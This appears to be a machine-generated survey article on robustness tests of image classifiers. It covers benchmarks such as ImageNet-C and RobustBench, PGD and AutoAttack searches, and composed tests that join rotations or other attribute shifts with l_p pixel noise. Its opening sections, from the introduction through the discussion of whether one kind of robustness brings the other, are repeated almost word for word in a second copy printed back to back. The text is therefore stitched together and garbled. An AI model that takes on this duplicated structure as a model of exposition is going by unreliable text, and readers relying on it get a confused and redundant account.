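# Natural attribute shifts combined with l_p adversarial noise in robustness tests of image classifiers

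## Natural variation and pixel noise: two kinds of test, and what it means to join them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "race car" or "golden retriever". Developers usually summarize its quality with a single number, accuracy, which is the share of pictures in a held-out test set that it labels correctly. Test pictures tend to come from the same source as the training pictures, so accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier will do on slightly different pictures. To measure that, a tester runs a robustness test, which involves changing the pictures without changing their correct labels, running the classifier again and counting the labels that are still right.

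Most of this research studies two kinds of change to an image. An attribute shift alters a natural property such as pose, colour, lighting, facial expression or setting. l_p noise adds a small amount to each pixel value, keeping the size of the whole addition, as measured by a norm (a measure of length, explained below), within a budget ε. Most studies test one or the other, but since 2017 a few research groups have applied both to the same image, which makes a joint perturbation. Joint tests are of practical use because someone who tampers with the pixels of a real photograph starts from whatever the camera took, which may already be tilted, dim or set somewhere unusual.

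### Average accuracy on varied images

The older way to test natural variation is to average a classifier's accuracy over many kinds of change. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes, and Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmark ImageNet-C by corrupting its test images. They used 15 corruptions, including fog, snow, blur, lowered contrast and several sorts of random noise, each at five severities. The score is the classifier's average accuracy over all types and severities. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that nobody in this test is trying to change the classifier's decision.

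Small details of such a benchmark can greatly change the results. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested one network on ImageNet-C's most severe Gaussian noise. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the publicly released files, which have the same noise but were also JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

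*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls corrupted images synthetic because they are edited, and reserves "natural distribution shift" for test sets of only unmodified photographs. One such set, ImageNetV2, was made by repeating the original ImageNet collection process. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes. Other sets group neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and the tester scores the classifier on the frame it handles worst in each group, so a natural test can also be a worst-case test.

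Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, and their main methodological point is that raw accuracy on shifted images misleads. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy and is plainly the less stable of the two. They therefore fit a curve β to models without any robustness training, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and define effective robustness as whatever a model f achieves beyond that prediction:

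$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Most robustness methods scored about zero on the natural shifts. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, but even these gained only a point or two on new datasets.

### Worst-case accuracy inside an l_p ball

The second tradition starts from an attacker. In the early 2010s researchers found that a change too small for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image it had handled correctly. The attacker's options need a precise limit, and the usual one is the l_p ball, the set of all additions δ with

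$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

For p = 2 the norm is ordinary Euclidean length. For p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an l_∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps between its darkest and brightest setting. Robust accuracy is then the share of images that the classifier f gets right under every addition in the ball. For N images x with labels y,

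$$R_{\text{noise}}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct label and 0 for an error, so the image counts as an error if even one δ causes a wrong label. In ImageNet-C, by contrast, a rare failure barely changes the average.

Nobody can check every δ, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers search instead. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

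$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{k}),y\big)\Big).$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label. Its gradient gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, α is the step size, and Π brings the result back into the ball. With l_∞ noise, Π simply clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.

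An attack can miss errors that exist, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack overstates robustness. To make results comparable, Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, around a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The last, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs and no gradients, which helps against defences that merely make gradients useless. Each attack runs only on images still classified correctly after the earlier attacks.

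Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced the figure to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%. This case is relevant to joint tests because adding a second kind of change enlarges the search space, so the search can miss more adversarial examples.

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which developers keep attacking the training images and train the classifier on the results. The leading models on the RobustBench leaderboard use it, many with millions of synthetic training images added. The leaderboard's main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. As of April 2026, an ordinarily trained network had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. An adversarially trained network from 2018 had 44.04%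 accuracy under attack, and the leader had 73.71%. RobustBench also ranks models on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The ImageNet figures below come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones.

| Test (l_∞ noise) | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
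| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The ImageNet row is somewhat suspect because Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone, which tends to overrate MeanSparse, an add-on to trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, above the official leader, but a better-fitted attack lowers its score to 73.10%, which puts it second. The ImageNet score itself looks about right, since *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for a Swin-L without the add-on, on a sample of 1,000 images.

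Bunzel also found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a higher result than those on the leaderboard, with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 95.76% clean accuracy. About a quarter of the images are still misclassified under noise that people can barely see. Robust models also lose clean accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture, by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, according to Bunzel.

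### Why the two tests stayed apart

Part of the reason is that the two kinds of test address different concerns. A company worried about bad weather wants to know how often its classifier will fail in a typical week, which it can estimate by averaging over weather conditions. If the company is worried about fraud instead, it expects the fraudster to look for the one input that works, and an average over harmless inputs doesn't show whether such an input exists.

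Small geometric changes can also fall far outside the pixel-noise budget. If a picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide slides sideways by one pixel, every pixel value changes by the full 255 steps, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget, but the picture still shows stripes. Rotation causes similarly large changes along sharp edges. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 5-degree rotation about the centre moves a point at the middle of one side almost 10 pixels. Raising ε enough to cover all such changes would make the test impossible to pass, because an l_∞ ball with ε = 1 contains every possible image, including those of other classes, and no classifier could be right on all of them.

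The l_p ball is also convenient. It takes one number to define, it works on any image, and PGD can search it with gradient steps and clipping. Croce and colleagues use budgets small enough that the true label should not change. A rotation is nearly as easy to specify, but "different lighting" or "a different setting" is not. Taori and colleagues observe that natural variations have no precise definition because nobody created them artificially. To search over smiles, a tester first needs a model that can generate them, and then has to check that each generated face still matches its label.

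The l_p ball is still not a good description of how a photograph can change. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small l_p noise necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a high rank on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in deployment.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

Testing pixel noise and natural variation separately would do little harm if training a classifier against one also protected it against the other. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, and some findings contradict each other.

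Ford and colleagues make the best case for a close link, and it rests on a piece of geometry. Imagine a linear classifier, whose correct and incorrect regions meet at a flat boundary. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image, and suppose the classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then exactly

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

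where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but it does govern how far away the noisy copies lie, which is about σ√n for n pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. An error rate of just 1% at that distance implies an error more than 20 times closer, where an attacker can find it.

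Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the linear prediction still holds for them. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that gives 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the relation between the two was close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both improved both quantities, but adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more. They also tested several published defences that later attacks had broken. None had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so random noise is an easy way to check a claimed defence.

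The argument is about Gaussian noise, however, which is itself a pixel-by-pixel change, so it gives no reason to expect adversarial training to help with fog. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved the average over the corruption benchmark and the results on blur, but worsened the results on fog and contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption of CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, against 85.7% for the ordinary one, a 30-point drop that was not visible in the improved average.

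Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two are independent. In their experiments, an adversarially trained network did about as well on common perturbations as a standard one, and training on common perturbations did not improve robustness to attacks.

Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, disagree with both papers. They suspected that earlier comparisons had mixed perturbations of unequal strength, so on five datasets they tuned an l_∞ attack and six other changes (elastic deformation, occlusion, Gaussian noise, a wave distortion, saturation and blur) until each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. Adversarial training made accuracy on the six changes worse, in some cases doubling the original 10-point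 drop. Training on the six changes improved accuracy under the attack, recovering all 10 points on two datasets and reducing the drop to 2 or 3 points on two others.

So the results from Gulshad and colleagues are evidence against a link in one direction only. Their positive result in the other direction is weak evidence for a link, because the attack was tuned to lower accuracy by only 10 points. At RobustBench's perturbation budget, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy falls to zero, so recovering from the weaker attack is little evidence that a network would withstand the stronger one.

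The results also conflict with those of Ford and colleagues on Gaussian noise, where adversarial training helped in one study and hurt in the other on at least one dataset. The studies used different networks, datasets and attack strengths, and any of these could explain the conflict.

Larger comparisons mostly suggest weak transfer, with some exceptions. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes, including l_p attacks, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. On two sets of video frames, adversarially trained models had 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness, meaning accuracy above what their standard accuracy predicted. But adversarial training had lowered standard accuracy so much that, for one common architecture, the adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same networks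 without it. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also did better on shifted datasets. Many of those models also had better clean accuracy, a confounder that effective robustness is designed to remove.

The newest evidence comes from Reznik and colleagues, who searched an image generator for pictures to which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently gave different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used in the search matched people's choices about half the time. Exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches each choice, so the average over all four must be near 50%, which makes this figure weak evidence against them. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a better measure. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while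 people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

My reading of all this would be that protection carries over to changes that resemble pixel noise, and cannot be relied on elsewhere.

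## Natural variation and pixel noise: two kinds of test, and what it means to join them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "race car" or "golden retriever". Developers usually measure its quality by accuracy, the share of pictures in a held-out test set that it labels correctly. Test pictures tend to come from the same source as the training pictures, so accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier will do on slightly different pictures. Robustness tests measure this by changing the pictures without changing their correct labels, then counting how many the classifier still gets right.

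Most of this research has studied two kinds of change to an image. An attribute shift alters a natural property such as pose, colour, lighting, facial expression or setting. l_p noise adds a small amount to each pixel value, and the size of the whole addition, as given by a norm (a measure of length, explained below), is capped at a budget ε. Most studies test one or the other, but since 2017 a few research groups have applied both to the same image, producing a joint perturbation. The practical reason for combining them is that someone who tampers with the pixels of a real photograph starts from whatever the camera took, which may already be tilted, dim or set somewhere unusual.

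### Average accuracy on varied images

Tests of natural variation usually measure average accuracy. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmark ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to its test images, including fog, snow, blur, lowered contrast and several sorts of random noise, each at five severities. The score is the classifier's accuracy averaged over all types and severities. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that nobody in this test is trying to change the classifier's decision.

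Small details of such a benchmark can greatly affect measured accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested one network on two versions of ImageNet-C's most severe Gaussian noise. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the publicly released files, which have the same kind of noise and were also JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

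*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls corrupted images synthetic because they are edited, and reserves "natural distribution shift" for test sets made only of unmodified photographs. One such set is ImageNetV2, which repeats the original effort to collect ImageNet's test images. Another is ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes. Other sets consist of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. The tester scores the classifier on the worst frame in each group, so a natural test can measure worst-case performance rather than an average.

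Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, and their main methodological point is that raw accuracy on shifted images misleads. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy and is plainly the less stable of the two. They therefore fit a curve β to models without any robustness training, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and define effective robustness as whatever a model f achieves beyond that prediction:

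$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Most robustness methods gave no such gain on the natural shifts. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, and even the accurate ones gained only a point or two on new datasets.

### Worst-case accuracy inside an l_p ball

The second tradition starts from an attacker. About 2013 researchers found that a change too small for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image it had handled correctly. The attacker's options need a precise limit, and the usual one is the l_p ball, the set of all additions δ with

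$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

For p = 2 the norm is ordinary Euclidean length. For p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an l_∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps between its darkest and brightest setting. Robust accuracy is then the share of images that the classifier f gets right under every addition in the ball. For N images x with labels y,

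$$R_{\text{noise}}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct label and 0 for an error, so the image counts as an error if even one δ causes a misclassification. In ImageNet-C, by contrast, a rare failure barely changes the average.

Nobody can check every δ, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers search instead. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

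$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{k}),y\big)\Big).$$

L is the loss, which grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label. Its gradient gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, α is the step size, and Π brings the result back into the ball. For l_∞ noise, Π just clips each pixel to within ε of its original value.

An attack can miss errors that exist, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack overstates robustness. To make results comparable, Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, around a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs and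 no gradients, which helps against defences that merely make gradients useless. Each attack runs only on the images that are still classified correctly after the earlier attacks.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.4%. This problem matters for joint tests because a second kind of change enlarges the search space, giving the search more room to miss inputs that fool the classifier.

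Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. Developers attack the images during training and train the classifier on the results. The leading models on the RobustBench leaderboard use this method, and most of them also trained on millions of synthetic images. The leaderboard's test with the most models uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. As of April 2026, an ordinarily trained network had 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack. An adversarially trained network from 2018 had 44.04% accuracy under attack, and the leader, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists first, had 73.71%. RobustBench also ranks models on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The ImageNet figures below come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones.

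| Test (l_∞ noise) | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet row may overstate robustness, because Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone, and AutoAttack tends to overrate models that use MeanSparse, an add-on for trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, above the official leader, but an attack better suited to the model lowers its score to 73.10%, which puts it second. The general level of the ImageNet row still looks about right, since *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for a Swin-L without the add-on, on a sample of 1,000 images.

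Bunzel also found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard, though higher results exist elsewhere. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 95.76% on clean images. So even with simple images and only ten classes, the model misclassifies about a quarter of them under noise that people can barely see. Protecting a model against such noise also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel puts the average loss at 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

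### Why the two tests stayed apart

Part of the reason is that the two kinds of test address different risks. A company worried about bad weather wants to know how often its classifier will fail in a typical week, which it can estimate by averaging over weather conditions. If the concern is fraud, the company expects the fraudster to search for one input that fools the classifier, so an average over harmless inputs doesn't measure its risk.

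Small geometric changes also separate the two kinds of test. If a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel value changes by the full 255 steps, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget, but the picture still shows stripes. Rotation has the same effect along sharp edges. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 5-degree rotation about the centre moves a point at the middle of one side almost 10 pixels. An l_∞ ball would need ε = 1 to include the stripe shift, and a ball that large contains every possible image, including all the images of other classes, so no classifier could satisfy the test for more than one class.

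The l_p ball is also convenient. It takes one number to define, it works on any image, and PGD can search it using gradient steps and clipping. Croce and colleagues use budgets small enough that the true label should not change. A rotation is nearly as easy to specify, but "different lighting" or "a different setting" is not. Taori and colleagues observe that natural variations have no precise definition because nobody created them artificially. To search over smiles, a tester first needs a way to generate them, and then has to check that the label is still correct for the altered face.

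Even so, the l_p ball does not describe well what can happen to a photograph. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small l_p noise necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

Testing robustness to pixel noise and natural variation separately would be less of a problem if training a classifier against one also protected it against the other. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, and some findings directly contradict each other.

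Ford and colleagues argue for a close link, and their argument rests on a piece of geometry. Imagine a linear classifier, whose correct and incorrect regions meet at a flat boundary. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image, and suppose the classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then exactly

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

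where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but it does govern how far away the noisy copies lie, which is about σ√n for n pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. An error rate of just 1% at that distance implies an error more than 20 times closer, where an attacker can find it.

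Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the linear prediction still held for them. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that gives a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error they could find using PGD. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both improved both quantities, though adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more. They also tested several published defences that later attacks had broken. None of these had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing on random noise is a useful check on a claimed defence that takes little compute.

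However, the argument is about Gaussian noise, which is itself a pixel-by-pixel change, so it gives no reason to expect adversarial training to help with fog. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved the average over the corruption benchmark and the results on blur, but worsened the results on fog and contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption of CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, against 85.7% for the ordinary one, so the improved average hid a loss of about 30 points.

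Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, conclude that the two are independent. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, summarise the earlier result as showing that adversarial training did not change accuracy on common perturbations and that training on common perturbations did not help against attacks. Their own experiments gave different results on both points.

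Gulshad and colleagues attributed the difference to unequal perturbation strengths. On five datasets, they tuned an l_∞ attack and six other changes (elastic deformation, occlusion, Gaussian noise, a wave distortion, saturation and blur) until each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. Adversarial training then made accuracy on the six changes worse, in some cases doubling the original drop. Training on the six changes improved accuracy under the attack, recovering all 10 points on two datasets and reducing the drop to 2 or 3 points on two others.

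So the results of Gulshad and colleagues are evidence against a link in one direction only. The improvement they found in the other direction is little evidence of robustness to strong attacks, because their attack was tuned to lower accuracy by only 10 points. At the perturbation budget RobustBench uses, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network loses all its accuracy. Their results also conflict with those of Ford and colleagues on Gaussian noise, where adversarial training helped in one study and, on at least one dataset, hurt in the other. The studies used different networks, datasets and methods of setting attack strength, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

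Larger comparisons tend to find weak transfer between the two kinds of robustness, with exceptions. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes, including l_p attacks, predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. On their two sets of video frames, adversarially trained models had on average 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what their standard accuracy predicted. But their standard accuracy was low, and for one common architecture, adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy also did better on shifted datasets. Many of those models also had higher clean accuracy, a confound that effective robustness is designed to remove.

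The newest evidence uses generated pictures. Reznik and colleagues searched an image generator for pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers gave different, confident answers, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used in the search matched people's choices about half the time. This is weak evidence against the classifiers, because each choice matches exactly one of the two that disagree, which forces the average over all four to be near 50%. A better measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

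Protection against pixel noise, then, often carries over to changes that resemble pixel noise, and nobody should count on it elsewhere.

### Union tests and composed tests

Nearly all of these studies apply one change per image. Good scores on noise and rotation, measured separately, don't show how well a model classifies a rotated image with noise on it. The same limit applies to MultiRobustBench, a leaderboard that Dai and colleagues published in 2023. It tests 16 models against 9 attack types at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks per model, but applies each attack separately.

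Some notation makes the alternatives exact. Write T_s(x) for the image x after an attribute shift with setting s, such as an angle or a brightness level, and S for the set of settings that the tester allows. In a union test the attacker may use the shift or the noise on each image, whichever works, but not both:

$$R_{\text{union}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\Big\{\min_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_s(x_i))=y_i\big],\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]\Big\}$$

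In a composed test the attacker may use both on the same image, each at full budget. If the attacker also picks the setting s, this is a composed test with a worst-case shift:

$$R_{\text{comp}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{s\in S}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(T_s(x_i)+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The attacker may instead control only the noise, while the shift comes from chance or from real data. That is a composed test with a sampled shift. With D as the distribution of settings, the score is a mean over shifts of the worst case over noise:

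$$R_{\text{sampled}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_s(x_i)+\delta)=y_i\big]\Big]$$

Croce and colleagues ran a test of this last kind in passing when they turned AutoAttack on shifted versions of CIFAR-10.

The composed set of images contains both single sets, provided the attacker is free to do nothing. Suppose S includes a setting that leaves the image alone. Choosing it turns T_s(x) + δ into x + δ, so every purely noisy image is in the composed set. The noise δ = 0 is always within budget, and choosing it leaves T_s(x), so every purely shifted image is there too. An attacker with more options can only do more damage, and therefore

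$$R_{\text{comp}}\ \le\ R_{\text{union}}\ \le\ \min\{R_{\text{shift}},\,R_{\text{noise}}\},$$

where R_shift is the score when the attacker has only the shift. The difference between the first two terms is the union-composition gap, the share of images that survive each change alone and fail under both. These inequalities hold for the true values. A tester who searches the larger set badly can report a composed score above the union score.

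A classifier with four inputs is enough to show such a gap. Suppose it is linear with weights (3, 1, 1, 1), a positive score is correct, and the input is (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The score is 3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.6. The noise can change each feature by up to 0.5. Since all the weights are positive, the worst noise lowers every feature by 0.5, which reduces the score by 0.5 × (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 3.0. The attribute shift swaps the first two features, a crude stand-in for moving an object within the picture, and turns the input into (0.2, 1, 0.2, 0.2).

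| Change | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | Correct |
| Noise alone | 0.6 | Correct |
| Swap alone | 2.0 | Correct |
| Swap and noise | −1.0 | Wrong |

The input passes the union test and fails the composed one because the swap lowers the score by 1.6 and the noise lowers it by 3.0, but the score started at only 3.6. The original input could withstand noise of up to 0.6 per feature before its score reached zero. The swapped input can withstand only about 0.33, which is less than the budget of 0.5. The swap also moves two features by 0.8, so no test with noise of 0.5 could have produced it. In a neural network, the two reductions need not add up, because the shift can also change how sensitive the network is to noise.

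The sampled test needs its own name because its score can differ from both of the others. If the swap happens at random with even odds, the attacker's noise succeeds on the same input half the time, so the score is 50%, between the union test's 100% and the composed test's 0%. The sampled score can also be higher than both. If the swap alone breaks an input that withstands the noise when unswapped, the union and composed scores are both 0%, while the sampled score is still 50%.

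## Rotations and translations with noise on top: Engstrom and colleagues, 2017 to 2019

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2017) were one of the first groups to run composed tests, and they used two simple attribute shifts, rotating a picture and sliding it within its frame. Their paper, *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, mostly studies these shifts alone and covers the experiment that combines them with noise in an appendix. They had to study the shifts first because a composed test with a worst-case shift needs a search that reliably finds that shift, and the usual gradient search did not.

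Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues also wrote a short workshop paper under the same title, in which they tested only on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The full paper added CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its 2019 revision gives new figures for many of the tests, some very different from the earlier ones.

### Three ways to search for the worst shift

The attacker chooses an angle θ and two offsets, δu and δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to a new position (u′, v′), where

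$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v .$$

The angle is at most 30 degrees in either direction. The offsets are at most 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. These limits are 8% to 11% of the image's width. Most pixels land between grid positions, so the program blends neighbouring values, and it fills the empty corners with black. The "Spatial Attack" in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still uses nearly the same limits, 30 degrees and 10% of the image size.

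Engstrom and colleagues searched these settings in three ways. Their gradient search runs PGD for 200 steps from a random start, adjusting the rotation angle and two offsets instead of the pixels. The worst-of-k search tries k random settings and keeps the most harmful, which requires no knowledge of the network's internals. The grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced settings. The 2017 version used 7 × 7 offsets and 31 angles, or 1,519 variants of each image. A grid search is impractical for pixel noise, since even two settings per pixel value would give 2^3072 combinations for a CIFAR-10 image.

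The 2019 revision reports these accuracies. "Trained on noise" means l_∞ adversarial training, and "trained on shifts" means training on images randomly rotated and translated within the test's limits.

| Network | Clean | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on noise | 80.21% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
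| CIFAR-10, trained on shifts | 90.02% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, trained on noise | 98.65% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, trained on shifts | 65.96% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

A tester who relied on the gradient search would estimate the standard CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 62.7%, when the true figure is at most 2.8%. Ten random tries lowered accuracy far more than 200 gradient steps. In the 2017 version, a single random shift lowered this network's accuracy to 60.8%, almost as low as the gradient search did (60.0%). On the ImageNet network trained on shifts, accuracy after the gradient search was slightly higher than clean accuracy.

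The weak gradient search also ranks networks in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, it makes the standard network look almost twice as robust as the one trained on noise, but under the grid search the noise-trained network is slightly more robust. On MNIST, the noise-trained network looks slightly more robust under the gradient search but is much less robust under the grid search.

### Why the gradient search fails

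PGD climbs towards higher loss from its starting point. If the loss has a low peak at 8 degrees and a high one at 20, a search that starts at 5 degrees will stop at 8. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and sideways offset, and the plots show many separate peaks. They also marked every angle that fooled the network for each of 50 images, and found them scattered over the range, with harmless angles in between.

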